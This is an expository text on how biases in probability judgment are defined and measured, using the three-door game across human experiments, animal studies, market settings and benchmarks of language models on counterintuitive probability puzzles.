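*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends this argument to a whole economy. In the classical model, a change in demand changes prices but not output. If some firms instead follow the near-rational policy of hiring and producing more whenever demand rises, changes in demand can make total output fluctuate.

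The size of the effect depends on how everyone else responds. When others can profit by acting against an error, for example by buying shares that careless traders have priced too low, a few well-informed people may be enough to correct it. When people do better by matching each other, as firms do if they lose customers by charging more than their competitors, a few irrational agents can lead the rational ones to act as they do.

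In the three-door game, a contestant can only stay or switch, so a choice cannot be slightly wrong, but the average cost of a wrong choice still depends on the fee for switching. Suppose the car is worth $30,000 and switching costs $9,900. The expected payoff is then $10,100 for switching and $10,000 for staying. A contestant who believes each remaining door has a 1/2 chance of hiding the car will stay and lose $100 on average. If switching is free, a contestant with the same belief who stays loses $10,000 on average. The first error looks near-rational and the second does not, but the criterion provides no cutoff between them.

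### Heuristics and their environments

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, questions the standard other researchers use to identify errors. He accepts that a bias is a systematic gap between people's judgments and a true value or norm, but argues that a rule of statistics is a sensible norm only if its assumptions fit the problem. The standard three-door game meets this condition because the contestant knows all the possible outcomes and how the host behaves. Gigerenzer argues that simple heuristics can work well when people do not know every possible outcome or its consequences, as is the case in many real decisions. He follows Herbert Simon, who urged economists to give up as-if models and study how people actually decide.

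The quality of a heuristic depends on where people use it. Always switching, for example, is a heuristic that requires no probability calculations. If the car is worth *V*, switching for free gains an average of *V*/3 over staying with the standard host, but loses *V* with a hostile host, who offers the switch only when the first pick is right. A contestant who meets both kinds of host and cannot tell them apart should keep switching as long as fewer than one offer in four comes from a hostile host.

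Gigerenzer's "bias bias" is the tendency to see a systematic bias where there is only random error, or no verifiable error at all. One cause is overlooking how small samples differ from large ones. For example, four tosses of a fair coin have 16 equally likely outcomes. Heads-heads-tails appears somewhere in four of them, and heads-heads-heads in only three. Someone who thinks heads-heads-tails is more likely to appear is therefore right, even though the two runs are equally likely in any three particular tosses. A researcher who considered only three tosses might mistake this belief for the gambler's fallacy.

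The wording of a problem can affect whether people solve it. Gigerenzer describes a study of 160 gynecologists who estimated how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Only 21% answered correctly when they received the information as conditional probabilities. After they learned to translate such probabilities into counts of people, 87% did. In another study, a two-hour course raised students' share of correct answers from 10% to 90%, and they did as well three months later. These results show that people can learn to avoid the error, but most of the doctors' answers before training were still wrong.

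Gigerenzer has also questioned whether consistent beliefs are more accurate. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, surveyed economists at the 2006 meeting of the American Economic Association about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. They measured how far two of each economist's beliefs departed from a restriction that Bayes' rule places on them: the probability that a man with cancer tests positive, and the probability that a man who tests positive has cancer.

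Economists with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average, while the consistent ones were substantially less accurate. The published version, *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016), more cautiously describes the consistent economists' beliefs about the risk of cancer as "if anything, less accurate". The men's decisions about testing depended more on advice from doctors and family than on their beliefs about cancer risks. This single survey about one test did not find that inconsistency was harmful, but that does not show it was harmless.

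Defenders of heuristics also argue that people reason in ways that suit the real world and fail only on artificial problems. In 1973, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy suggested that people revise their beliefs too little in experiments because they are used to everyday events, which are less independent than draws from an urn. A new observation that partly repeats earlier ones should change a belief less.

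Benjamin is not convinced by this explanation. Researchers have little evidence of what real-world random processes are like, and some explain the gambler's fallacy by assuming the opposite kind of dependence, in which one outcome makes the next less likely to match it. People also make errors about coin tosses, which are familiar to everyone. And they give inconsistent answers when asked about the same process in different ways, so no single set of beliefs about the world, even a realistic one, can explain all of their answers.

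### The bias-variance argument

There is also a mathematical case for rules that are systematically wrong. If someone estimates a fixed quantity from samples, the average squared error of the estimates has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Here *bias* is the average estimate minus the true value, and *variance* measures how much the estimates scatter from sample to sample. A rule with some bias and little variance can be more accurate than an unbiased rule with a large variance. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton use this result to explain how simple heuristics can outperform more complicated methods.

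Suppose a contestant doesn't know the host's rules and has to estimate how often switching wins. The true probability is 2/3. The contestant could watch three earlier games and use the proportion in which switching would have won as the estimate.

| Games in which switching wins | Probability | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1/27 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 1 of 3 | 6/27 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 2 of 3 | 12/27 | 2/3 | 0 |
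| 3 of 3 | 8/27 | 1 | 1/9 |

The average estimate is 2/3, so this method has no bias, but its average squared error is 2/27, or 0.074. A contestant who ignores the games and always says 1/2 has a bias of −1/6 and no variance. The squared error is then 1/36, or 0.028, so the biased rule is more accurate. With *n* games, the unbiased method has an average squared error of 2/(9*n*), so it is more accurate than the biased rule only when *n* is greater than 8. With three games, an estimate halfway between 1/2 and the observed proportion is slightly better than either method, with an average squared error of 0.025.

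More accurate estimates do not always lead to better choices, however. If switching is free, the contestant who watches three games switches if switching won at least two of them. This leads to the wrong choice in seven cases out of 27, for an average regret of 0.086*V*. A contestant who always says 1/2 and tosses a coin has an average regret of 0.167*V*. At a fee of 0.4*V*, staying is best and the ranking reverses. The contestant who says 1/2 stays and has no regret, while the one who watches three games switches if switching won all three, for an average regret of 0.02*V*.

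The argument doesn't count against Bayes' rule either, because a Bayesian who starts out thinking 1/2 is the most likely value and then watches three games will also end up between 1/2 and the observed proportion. A contestant who knows the standard rules can calculate the answer of 2/3 without a sample, so there is no variance for a biased rule to reduce.

### Raising the stakes

Economists have often responded to evidence of bias by predicting that people would get the answer right if enough money were at stake. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this prediction with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different kind with a bonus for a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each session to a standard bonus of about $1.30 or a high bonus of about $130, more than the median student's monthly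 income.

The students worked on four kinds of problem. In the Cognitive Reflection Test, an answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, not 10. Another kind tested *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when interpreting new evidence. If 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it, a woman with a positive result has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer.

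A card task involved choosing which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. The fourth problem measured *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The table shows the results for the first three problems.

| Task | Correct with standard bonus | Change with high bonus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, given as probabilities | 11% | −2.7 |
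| Base rates, given as counts | 25% | +7.5 |
| Card task with numbers and colors | 19% | −4.8 |
| Card task about the drinking age | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. Anchoring was about as strong with either bonus. The evidence against an improvement is strongest for the two abstract tasks, where the results rule out gains of more than three or four points. A gain of up to 18 points is still possible on the task that gives base rates as counts.

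The students tried harder for the high bonus, taking 39% longer to answer, so indifference does not explain the results well. Enke and colleagues conclude that many students lacked the right way to look at the problem. Across the tasks, an extra minute of work was associated with only about one more correct answer in 100. A group of 68 researchers and students had predicted much larger gains, with performance improving by about 25% with the standard bonus and by another 25% with the high one.

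For the base-rate problems, the bonus depended on giving nearly the correct probability, so the experiment is good evidence about errors under the probability criterion. Students kept making these errors even when a correct answer could earn them a month's income. But they did not have to choose between options on either side of a threshold, so the results do not show how often a wrong belief leads to a wrong choice.

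### Markets and self-selection

Another common response is that markets correct individual errors. In 1987, Colin Camerer tested whether mistakes in probability affect prices in a laboratory market. Benjamin reports that in this and similar experiments, prices were influenced by base-rate neglect and by *exact representativeness*, the tendency to overrate an explanation when a sample looks exactly like what the explanation describes. The effects were weak and shrank as traders gained experience. A realistic setting does not always reduce these errors. In a study from 2000, base-rate neglect was stronger when traders thought in terms of stocks than in terms of balls and urns.

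The effect may also not show up in prices. Benjamin suggests that competition between life insurers might keep prices close to the true cost of the risk even if customers misjudge that risk. Customers' errors would then affect who buys insurance but not its price.

Markets could reduce errors simply because people who doubt their own judgment stay out. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) studied this in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, with 2,153 online participants and 15 problems, including base-rate neglect and the gambler's fallacy. After each problem, some participants joined a group of ten and bet up to 100 points that their own answer was right. Others bid in an auction for a bonus that depended on their answer, or decided how many votes to give that answer in a committee.

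In the betting market, the price of the correct answer is the share of all points bet that went on it:

price = points bet by people with the correct answer ÷ points bet by everyone

If five of the ten are right and everyone bets the same amount, the price is 50%. If those five and one person with a wrong answer each bet 100 points, and the other four bet nothing, the price rises to 500/600, or 83%, which makes the group look much better informed than it is.

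Participants solved only 28% of the problems on average. Those with correct answers bet an average of 64.8 points, compared with 47.4 for the rest, so the betting reduced errors overall. The effect varied greatly by problem. Betting reduced errors about compound growth a good deal but barely changed base-rate neglect. It worsened the *winner's curse*, the mistake of bidding without considering that a low-value item is easier to win.

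The difference depended largely on whether people who were right were more confident. The correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.39 for the gambler's fallacy to −0.13 for a problem about regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow extreme ones. Across the 15 problems, a higher correlation went with a larger improvement. General overconfidence mattered much less. In an auction, for instance, if everyone becomes more confident and raises their bid by the same amount, the same people still win.

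Self-selection is therefore unlikely to correct the even-odds answer in a market if people who give it are as confident as people who answer correctly, and many of vos Savant's critics were very confident. Real markets can also reduce errors in ways that Enke, Graeber and Oprea deliberately left out of their experiment. Traders can learn from their results, profit from other people's mistakes, or run out of money.

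### One contestant under four criteria

Suppose a contestant knows the standard rules, says that each closed door has a 1/2 chance of hiding the car, and switches when the offer is free. The table shows the verdict on this contestant, and on what they would do at two different fees if they acted on that belief. The car is again worth $30,000.

| Criterion | Free: switches | Fee of $9,900: stays | Fee of $3,000: stays |
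|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Biased: the correct probability is 2/3 | Biased | Biased |
| Choice | Not biased: switching is the best choice | Biased: switching is better | Biased: switching is better |
| Cost | Not biased: no expected loss | Near-rational: loses $100 | Biased: loses $7,000 |
| Environment | Not biased if fewer than one offer in four comes from a hostile host | Depends on which fees are common | Depends on which fees are common |

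In the free game, the contestant is biased only under the probability criterion. With a fee, whether the contestant is biased under the environment criterion depends on what else the contestant encounters. Refusing to pay is right at any fee above $10,000, so a contestant who mostly faces fees that high will do well by treating the doors as equal.

The favorable verdicts in the free game also depend on the assumption that the contestant switches every time. Someone who thinks the doors are equally likely to hide the prize may have tossed a coin, and we can't rule that out from one observed switch.

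## How people choose, judge and trade in the three-door game

Most people keep their first door when they play the three-door game only once. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018), a review of 26 articles, reports that between 79% and 87% of participants stayed in studies from several countries. Most people also think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas* (Watzek, Whitham and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2006 study in which De Neys and Verschueren let participants answer "the chances are equal" as well as stay or switch, and 86% chose that answer.

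The belief that the two remaining doors are equally likely to win cannot alone explain why most people stay. If everyone chose by tossing a coin, half would switch. If instead some people have a separate reason to stay and the rest toss a coin, 58% must have such a reason for 79% to stay, and 74% for 87% to stay.

The two tendencies also seem to develop at different ages. In a 2007 study by De Neys, 12-year-olds were as likely to say that staying gave the best chance of winning as that the chances were equal. The great majority of 17-year-olds said the chances were equal. Watzek and colleagues suggest that the attachment to a first choice comes early, perhaps from emotion, and that the equal-odds rule comes later because it takes some calculation.

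### Regret and attachment to the first door

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people stay with their first door. People may expect to feel worse if they give up the winning door than if they never had it. They may also value the first door more because it is theirs, or feel that they picked it with some skill (the *illusion of control*).

There is good evidence that regret is one reason people stay with their first door. People report more regret when they lose after switching than when they lose after staying. Petrocelli and Harris had students play 60 games and found that losing after a switch produced more thoughts like "if I had stayed, I would have won". The students also overestimated how often they had lost by switching, which could keep people from learning that switching is better. In another experiment with 60 games, Efendic and Drace repeatedly told some students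 to rely on their feelings, and those students switched less than the others.

If people are attached to a door because they picked it, they should switch more often when someone else picks it for them. Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev (2009) let a computer make the first choice, and switching increased. Tubau and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which about half of the participants still kept the door assigned to them. Tubau and colleagues interpret this as a remaining attraction to the first door, but choosing at random would also produce about half.

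Clearer evidence comes from a version with no difficult probabilities, in which the host opens nothing and offers to exchange the player's first choice for both of the other doors. People switched in 58% of these games over ten rounds, compared with 41% in the standard game. Two doors are plainly better than one, so a belief in equal odds can hardly explain why people so often kept their first choice.

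Larger prizes increase switching in repeated games, which Tubau and colleagues see as a sign that the preference for staying is emotional. But a larger prize alone should not change the choice of someone who thinks the odds are exactly even, because the expected payoffs of the two doors remain equal, though it could do so for someone who has begun to suspect that switching is better. Suppose a contestant gives the other door a probability of 0.55 and dislikes switching as much as losing a dollar. Switching has an expected advantage of one tenth of the prize, so this contestant stays if the prize is below $10 and switches if it is above.

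### When the advantage is obvious

Economists have found much less evidence of attachment. In *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly* (James, Friedman and colleagues, 2018), 77 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each played 30 rounds in three blocks of ten. Each win paid $0.70, so always switching would earn $14 on average and always staying would earn $7, plus a fee for taking part. The students averaged about $12.

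The researchers compared ten versions of the game. In six of them, the person running the game did not reveal a losing option, and told the students that switching would win if the prize was in either of the two places they had not picked. The chance of winning is still 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching, but this is much easier to see. Students switched in 91.7% of rounds in the version that otherwise matched the standard game, compared with 44.6% in the standard game. Across all six versions, the rate ranged from 77.6% to 91.7%.

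In other versions, a die rather than the student chose the first option. Students switched slightly less after the die chose in three of the four comparisons, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. If they were attached to their own picks, they should have switched more after the die chose. James and colleagues conclude that most of the problem is a failure to update probabilities correctly.

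The effect of the die is a better test of attachment than the effect of making the odds obvious. When people think the two remaining doors are equally likely to win, attachment can decide their choice. Making the odds obvious removes that tie, so a large rise in switching is compatible with both causes. The die test has a limitation too, because people may become attached to an option that chance assigned to them. The students were also already switching almost half the time in the standard game, far more than people do when they play once, so regret may matter most in a first game and fade with practice.

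It is unclear why people who could trade one door for two switched so much more often here than in the experiment Tubau and colleagues describe. Differences in wording, payment or feedback could have contributed.

### Practice changes choices more than beliefs

In an earlier experiment, published in 1998, Friedman studied how people learn in the game. Participants played repeatedly with playing cards and recorded the results. Friedman tracked whether switching would have won the previous round and how much more a player would have earned so far by always switching than by always staying. People were more likely to switch after a round in which switching would have won, and when payoffs were higher.

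Following the last result is a poor way to learn this game, because staying wins one round in three. A player who switches only when switching would have won the previous round switches in two thirds of rounds and wins 5/9 of the time (55.6%). Always switching wins 66.7% of the time, so this player's average regret is one ninth of the prize per round.

A running total is more reliable, but it can mislead over a few rounds. In ten rounds, there is about a 21% chance that switching would have won no more often than staying. When James and colleagues repeated the analysis, the previous round no longer had a significant effect. A running total in favor of switching was associated with more switching, but this was significant in only one of their two models.

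Other experiments asked for probabilities as well as choices. Franco-Watkins, Derks and Dougherty (2003) gave 142 students 30 practice rounds with three or ten cards, followed by a final problem with doors. Practice increased switching but did not improve the students' probability judgments. In another of their experiments, students first watched a simulated player's results. After seeing switching win 90% of the time in a rigged game, students still switched less than half the time, but after seeing staying win 90% of the time, every student stayed.

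Saenen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2015 experiment. They had 68 students play at least 80 rounds with cards and asked for their probabilities at several points. Feedback that separated the results of staying from those of switching made one group switch more often, but the group's stated probabilities did not become more accurate at any stage. In a third study, only one of 17 participants could describe the best strategy after about 250 rounds, and even that participant did not clearly show that they understood why it works.

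Some players noticed that switching won more often but still believed the two remaining doors had equal odds. They explained the results by supposing that the computer program favored switching. This inference was reasonable given their belief, and it let them switch without changing their view of the puzzle. Such a player would have no reason to switch in a game run by someone else.

Guided explanations improve judgments. When Krauss and Wang (2003) asked people to imagine being the host and to count in how many of three arrangements the contestant would win by switching, the share who correctly justified switching rose from 3% to 39%. Part of the difficulty may be that people misjudge the probabilities before any door opens. Only about half of undergraduates understood that the two unchosen options together have a 2/3 chance of including the prize, and only a quarter gave the correct probability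 (1) that at least one of the two is a loser.

### One box out of a hundred

Adding options makes the advantage of switching much larger. If a contestant picks one of 100 boxes and a host who knows where the prize is removes 98 losing boxes from the other 99, the remaining unchosen box has the prize with probability 99/100. Staying then has a regret of 98% of the prize's value, compared with a third in the standard game.

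Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev tried this in games that people played only once. In two experiments, between 30% and 50% of players still kept their first box. The rest switched, but when asked for the probabilities, they tended to say the two remaining boxes were equally likely to hold the prize.

People's choices are consistent with a belief in equal odds, but that belief cannot explain why they switch more often with 100 boxes than with three, if they give the same probability in both cases. Stibel and colleagues argue that choices respond to the strength of the evidence for each option, while stated probabilities respond to it much less. If so, contestants act on a belief that differs from the one they report. People may instead still believe the odds are equal but feel less attached to a first pick that was so unlikely to be right.

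Choice and judgment are not completely separate, either. In 2014, Saenen and colleagues tested 385 students with three, ten or 50 cups. Most again judged the final odds to be even, but students gave correct probabilities more often with ten or 50 cups than with three.

A different story can have a similar effect without changing the number of options. Burns and Wieth described three boxers, one of whom is the best. The contestant bets on one, the other two fight, and the contestant may then switch the bet to the winner. In the most successful versions, about half of the participants switched, but fewer than 20% gave the correct probabilities. Many participants therefore made the best choice without giving the correct probabilities.

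### Pigeons and people

Pigeons can learn to choose well without stating any probability. Herbranson and Schroeder's *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?* (2010) tested six birds in a chamber with three lighted keys. After a bird pecked one key, the lights went out for one second, then the pecked key and one other lit up again. If the bird then pecked the winning key, it got about three seconds of access to grain. As in the standard game, switching won two thirds of the time.

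The pigeons switched in 36% of the rounds on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. They received food in 47% of the rounds at first and 64% by the end, close to the maximum a player can expect. Six other birds played a reversed game, in which the computer placed the prize after the first peck so that staying won two thirds of the time. By the fifteenth day, these birds switched in 4% of the rounds. The birds had therefore learned which action won more often, and did not simply prefer switching.

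Students played the same two games on a touch screen, with no story about doors or a host. Only six students played each game. The table shows how often each group switched.

| | Switching wins 2/3: start | Switching wins 2/3: end | Staying wins 2/3: start | Staying wins 2/3: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 36% | 96% | 30% | 4% |
| Students | 57% | 66% | 30% | 28% |

The students' final switching rates are close to the share of rounds that switching won in each game. Choosing an option about as often as it wins is called *probability matching*, and it wins less often than always choosing the better option. James and colleagues found that matching did little to explain the choices in their own experiment, where 28 of the 77 students switched well over two thirds of the time.

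Herbranson and Schroeder's data are weak evidence for the suggestion in their paper's title that birds are better at the task than people. The pigeons played up to 100 rounds a day for 30 days, while the students played only 200 rounds in total. Mazur and Kahlbaugh later found that pigeons and college students both switched about 70% of the time, though individuals varied widely. Zentall, Case and Collins found that a pigeon's preference for particular keys could help or hinder its learning, depending on whether the bird made the first choice itself.

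Results for monkeys also vary. In 2013, Klein and colleagues found that three of seven rhesus macaques and five of 15 people learned to switch on most rounds. Watzek and colleagues tested 24 capuchin monkeys, seven macaques and 100 students on versions of the game with three and eight options, for up to 500 rounds of each. All three species quickly learned to switch consistently, especially with eight options. A species' performance seems to depend heavily on the details of the game and the amount of practice.

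### Competition, conversation and prices

People outside the laboratory can often talk to each other or see what their competitors do. In *Do Institutions Promote Rationality?* (2002; journal version 2004), Slembeck and Tyran tested whether this would correct the error. They assigned 93 students to four versions of a 40-round computerized game, which had students communicate, compete, do both, or do neither. They conclude that competition and communication can eliminate the error.

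"Eliminate" can't mean that everyone always switched, because Saenen and colleagues include this experiment among those in which switching never reached 100%. The experiment mainly measured whether people stayed or switched. If one member of a group recommends switching, the others can follow that advice while still thinking the odds are even. The experiment therefore shows that groups can learn to choose well, but not that their members learn the probabilities.

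The same applies to market prices. Suppose traders can buy a ticket that pays $30,000 if the car is behind the unchosen closed door. The ticket is worth $20,000 on average, but traders who believe in equal odds value it at $15,000. A single trader who knows the correct probability can win an auction for the ticket by bidding slightly more than $15,000, so the price still looks as if everyone believes in equal odds. If two traders know the probability, they will bid against each other until the price approaches $20,000, however many of the others are wrong.

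In 2004, Kluger and Wyatt tested whether the error affects prices in laboratory markets based on the three-door game. The effect was smaller in markets that included sophisticated traders, as expected, since prices in such markets depend mostly on the best-informed traders. The price can therefore be correct even when the typical trader's answer is wrong. This result is narrower than the general argument that markets correct mistakes, because it requires enough informed traders with enough money to compete.

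### What one answer reveals about a person

Among people who have never played the game, an answer of "equally likely" predicts staying fairly well. Across 13 studies of the standard puzzle, an average of 85.5% of people stayed and 14.5% switched. In De Neys and Verschueren's experiment, 86% said the odds were equal. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 83% of the people who believed the odds were equal would have stayed, even if everyone who switched also held that belief.

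That estimate is rough because it combines different groups who answered different questions. It also depends on most people preferring to stay, which the answer itself does not show. After practice, people may give the same answer but switch most of the time.

A player's choice in a free game does not reveal what they believe about the odds either. Someone who switches may have calculated the 2/3 chance of winning, learned from experience, or followed advice. Charging a fee would help to tell these cases apart, but most of these experiments did not charge one.

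Even a person's written answer about the choice may not match what they do in a game. In Watzek and colleagues' experiment, students played the game on a computer, then read the classic puzzle on paper and said whether they would stay or switch. Most said they would stay, although they had just spent up to 45 minutes learning to switch.

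## What language models get wrong on counterintuitive probability items

In June 2026, Avena and colleagues reported that language models solved nearly all the textbook probability problems they were given but often failed on puzzles designed to mislead. The researchers tested 16 configurations, using models from eight companies (OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, Mistral AI and xAI) with and without *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

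Fifty of the problems came from a textbook for introductory courses at Italian universities. The other 20 were counterintuitive, meaning common rules of thumb tend to give the wrong answer. Each configuration answered every problem four times, and its score was its average share of correct answers.

The mean score was 0.96 on the textbook problems and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. Nine configurations scored above 0.99 on the textbook problems, but the highest score on the counterintuitive ones was 0.84, by ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking. Chain of thought made little difference on the textbook problems but helped much more on the counterintuitive ones, where it improved the scores of every model except Mistral Large 3.

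Misleading intuitions are not the only cause of the gap, because some of the counterintuitive problems also need long calculations. In one, two players look under 100 cups in different orders for coins showing heads, and the published solution adds up four kinds of case over the whole game. The set also has only 20 problems, so each is worth five percentage points, and a score of 0.84 is equivalent to missing about three.

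### The golden sheep

One of the 20 problems is the disguised three-door game in which the usual advice to switch is wrong. The doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden sheep", which the contestant wants because a billionaire would pay a great deal to get it back. The host knows where the car is but cannot tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep. The possible answers are "Switch", "Not Switch" and "Equivalent".

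Bayes' rule gives the answer in the same way as for the standard game:

| First door hides | Initial probability | Probability that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If the first door hides the golden sheep, the host has to avoid the car and can only show the ordinary sheep. If the first door hides the car, the host can show either sheep and shows the ordinary one half the time. Keeping the first door therefore wins with probability 2/3 and switching with probability 1/3. If the golden sheep is worth *V*, switching loses *V*/3 on average, which is what staying loses in the standard game.

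Avena and colleagues suggest that the models that answered "Switch" may have been repeating the classic solution. But a model could also have reached that answer by overlooking the change of prize and calculating correctly for the car. The two closed doors hide the golden sheep and the car, so someone who wants the car should switch, and will get it two times out of three.

If the contestant could also sell the car for *K*, keeping the first door would be better by (*V* − *K*)/3, so "Not Switch" would be correct only if the reward for the sheep, *V*, were larger than *K*. This complication doesn't arise in the problem because the stated goal is to win the sheep.

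"Equivalent" is also wrong, but it does not imply a choice of door. A contestant who believed it and tossed a coin would lose *V*/6 on average. The benchmark scores both "Switch" and "Equivalent" as zero.

### Which wrong answers cost something

In some altered versions of the puzzle, a model that repeats "switch" does not lower its chance of winning. *Misguided Attention*, a collection by the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), includes two such versions. In one, the host opens the contestant's own door and shows a goat. The contestant then picks door 3 and may switch to door 2. Nothing favors either door, so each has a 1/2 chance of hiding the car. A model that answers "switch, 2/3" gets the probability wrong, but its choice is no worse than staying. The collection's notes from 2024 list GPT-4o and Yi-Large as solving this version and GPT-4 Turbo as failing.

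The other version has two luxury cars and one donkey. The host opens a door the contestant did not pick and shows a car. If the host always shows a car, the contestant's own door hides the other car with probability 2/3, so switching lowers the chance of winning a car from 2/3 to 1/3. If the host opened the door at random, switching makes no difference to the chance of winning a car. The puzzle does not include the host's rule for choosing a door. cpldcpu notes that most models propose a strategy that wins the donkey, but that strategy is a mistake only if the host always shows a car.

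A four-door puzzle in *SAGE-32B* (2026), a paper about a model of that name, also leaves out how the opened doors were chosen. A user picks door 1, sees goats behind doors 2 and 3, and asks for the exact probability of winning by switching to door 4. The model assumes that the host knows where the car is and must show goats, and it answers 3/4, which is correct under that assumption. The paper describes 1/2 as a fallacy that GPT-4o often commits, but 1/2 is correct if the doors were opened at random. SAGE-32B then checks its answer by imagining 100 doors, but it assumes the same host, so the check doesn't test that assumption.

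The table sorts these games by how much the contestant loses by following each answer when switching is free. *V* is the value of the prize the contestant wants.

| Game | Staying wins | Switching wins | Loss from "switch" | Loss from "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | *V*/3 |
| Host opens a door at random and shows a goat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Host offers a switch only if the first pick is right | 1 | 0 | *V* | 0 |
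| Golden sheep | 2/3 | 1/3 | *V*/3 | 0 |
| Host opens the contestant's own door | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cars and a donkey, host always shows a car | 2/3 | 1/3 | *V*/3 | 0 |
| Two cars and a donkey, host opens at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four doors, host always shows goats | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | *V*/2 |
| Four doors, host opens at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In four of the nine games, neither answer can be a decision error unless there is a fee, so an evaluator who marks "switch" as wrong in those games is scoring a belief. In the other five, "switch" is the worse answer in three and "stay" in two, so a model that always gives the same answer would get some of them wrong. The evaluator also has to state the host's rule, because changing that rule alone moves the games with cars and a donkey and the games with four doors from one group to the other.

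### Numbers, recommendations and explanations

Most benchmark items do not ask for a choice. The 20 counterintuitive problems that Avena and colleagues published call for these kinds of answer:

- a probability (eight problems)
- a ratio of two probabilities or averages (four)
- an expected value (two)
- a judgment of which of two things is more likely (two)
- a statement chosen from a list (two)
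- the stake that would make a bet fair (one)
- a recommended action (one, the golden sheep)

The average of 0.59 combines all of these. A model's wrong number can still lead to the right action. In one problem, Alice opens one of two envelopes and finds 8 million. One envelope contains twice as much as the other, so the other holds either 4 million or 16 million, and the simple average of those amounts is 10 million. But the organizers' prize fund has a random upper limit between 10 and 25 million, which makes 16 million less likely than 4 million. The published answer for the expected value of switching is about 8.06 million. An answer of 10 million is far too high, but it would still lead to the right decision, which is to switch, because both figures are above 8 million.

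Whether Alice should keep her envelope depends on which amounts the rules allow. The figure of 8.06 million matches a calculation in which both the limit and the prize are whole millions. If they can be any whole number of currency units, the same calculation gives about 7.93 million, and Alice should keep her envelope. A model that uses the second interpretation gets a figure within 2% of the answer key but recommends the opposite action. The wrong choice would cost Alice little under either interpretation, because both figures are close to 8 million.

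When Avena and colleagues tried multiple-choice versions of almost all the problems, the models did better than with open questions. One reason the researchers suggest is that the correct option can hint at how to solve the problem.

In *Intern-Decision*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested small models that assign a probability to every option on a fixed list instead of writing an answer. Their main tests, published in October 2026, measure how often a model picks the right option, and the largest model averaged 90.02% across seven of them. A separate test scores the probabilities on 96 cases where the exact probabilities are known, made from 48 settings with the options in two orders. The cases include three-door games, in which the question is where the prize is, not whether to switch.

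The case with an informed host omits which door the host opened, which removes a common source of dispute about the probability that switching wins. *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010) shows that if the first pick has a 1/3 chance of being right, always switching wins 2/3 of the time, however the host chooses between two goats. How the host chooses can change the probability only for someone who knows which door is open.

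The score is a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for all the options. In this game, three possible answers have the following expected scores, where lower is better:

| Probability given to the other door | Expected score | Choice when switching is free |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.444 | Switch |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | Either |
| 1 | 0.667 | Switch |

A model that gives the other door a probability of 1/2 gets a better score than one that gives it a probability of 1, although the second model always makes the best choice when switching is free. The score is an average over many possible switching fees, and it penalizes the second model because that model would pay almost the full value of the car to switch.

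Zhu and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities by *temperature scaling*, which uses a single setting to make all of a model's probabilities more even or more extreme. On the 96 cases, this lowered the expected Brier score from 0.628 to 0.550 and the expected calibration error from 0.213 to 0.089. The adjustment never changes which option has the highest probability, so a contestant who follows the model in a free three-door game would pick the same door before and after it. The adjustment could change the choice only if there were a fee.

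Explanations are a third kind of record, and they can be inconsistent with the final answer. In an early measurement with models from 2023, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi graded the reasoning and the answer separately on 12 cognitive tasks. The table shows the share of all responses in three of their categories.

| Model | Right answer, sound reasoning | Right answer, faulty reasoning | Wrong answer, sound reasoning |
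|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Llama 2 7b | 2.5% | 19.2% | 0% |

Llama 2 7b gave the right answer 21.7% of the time, but nearly nine in ten of those answers followed from faulty reasoning. Bard made the opposite error in a reply about which letters to turn over to check a postage rule. Its explanation correctly concluded that two letters need checking, but its final answer named only one. A user who acted on the answer rather than the explanation would miss a letter.

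Wang and Zhong (2024), in *Not All Bias is Bad*, gave three models 205 multiple-choice questions about biases, with and without an option to say "I am not sure". With that option, GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 66.8% to 38.5% of all questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens when the model abstains. Abstaining may prevent a mistake if a person then takes over. But if the contestant keeps the first door, abstaining in the standard game lowers the expected winnings by *V*/3, as much as answering "stay".

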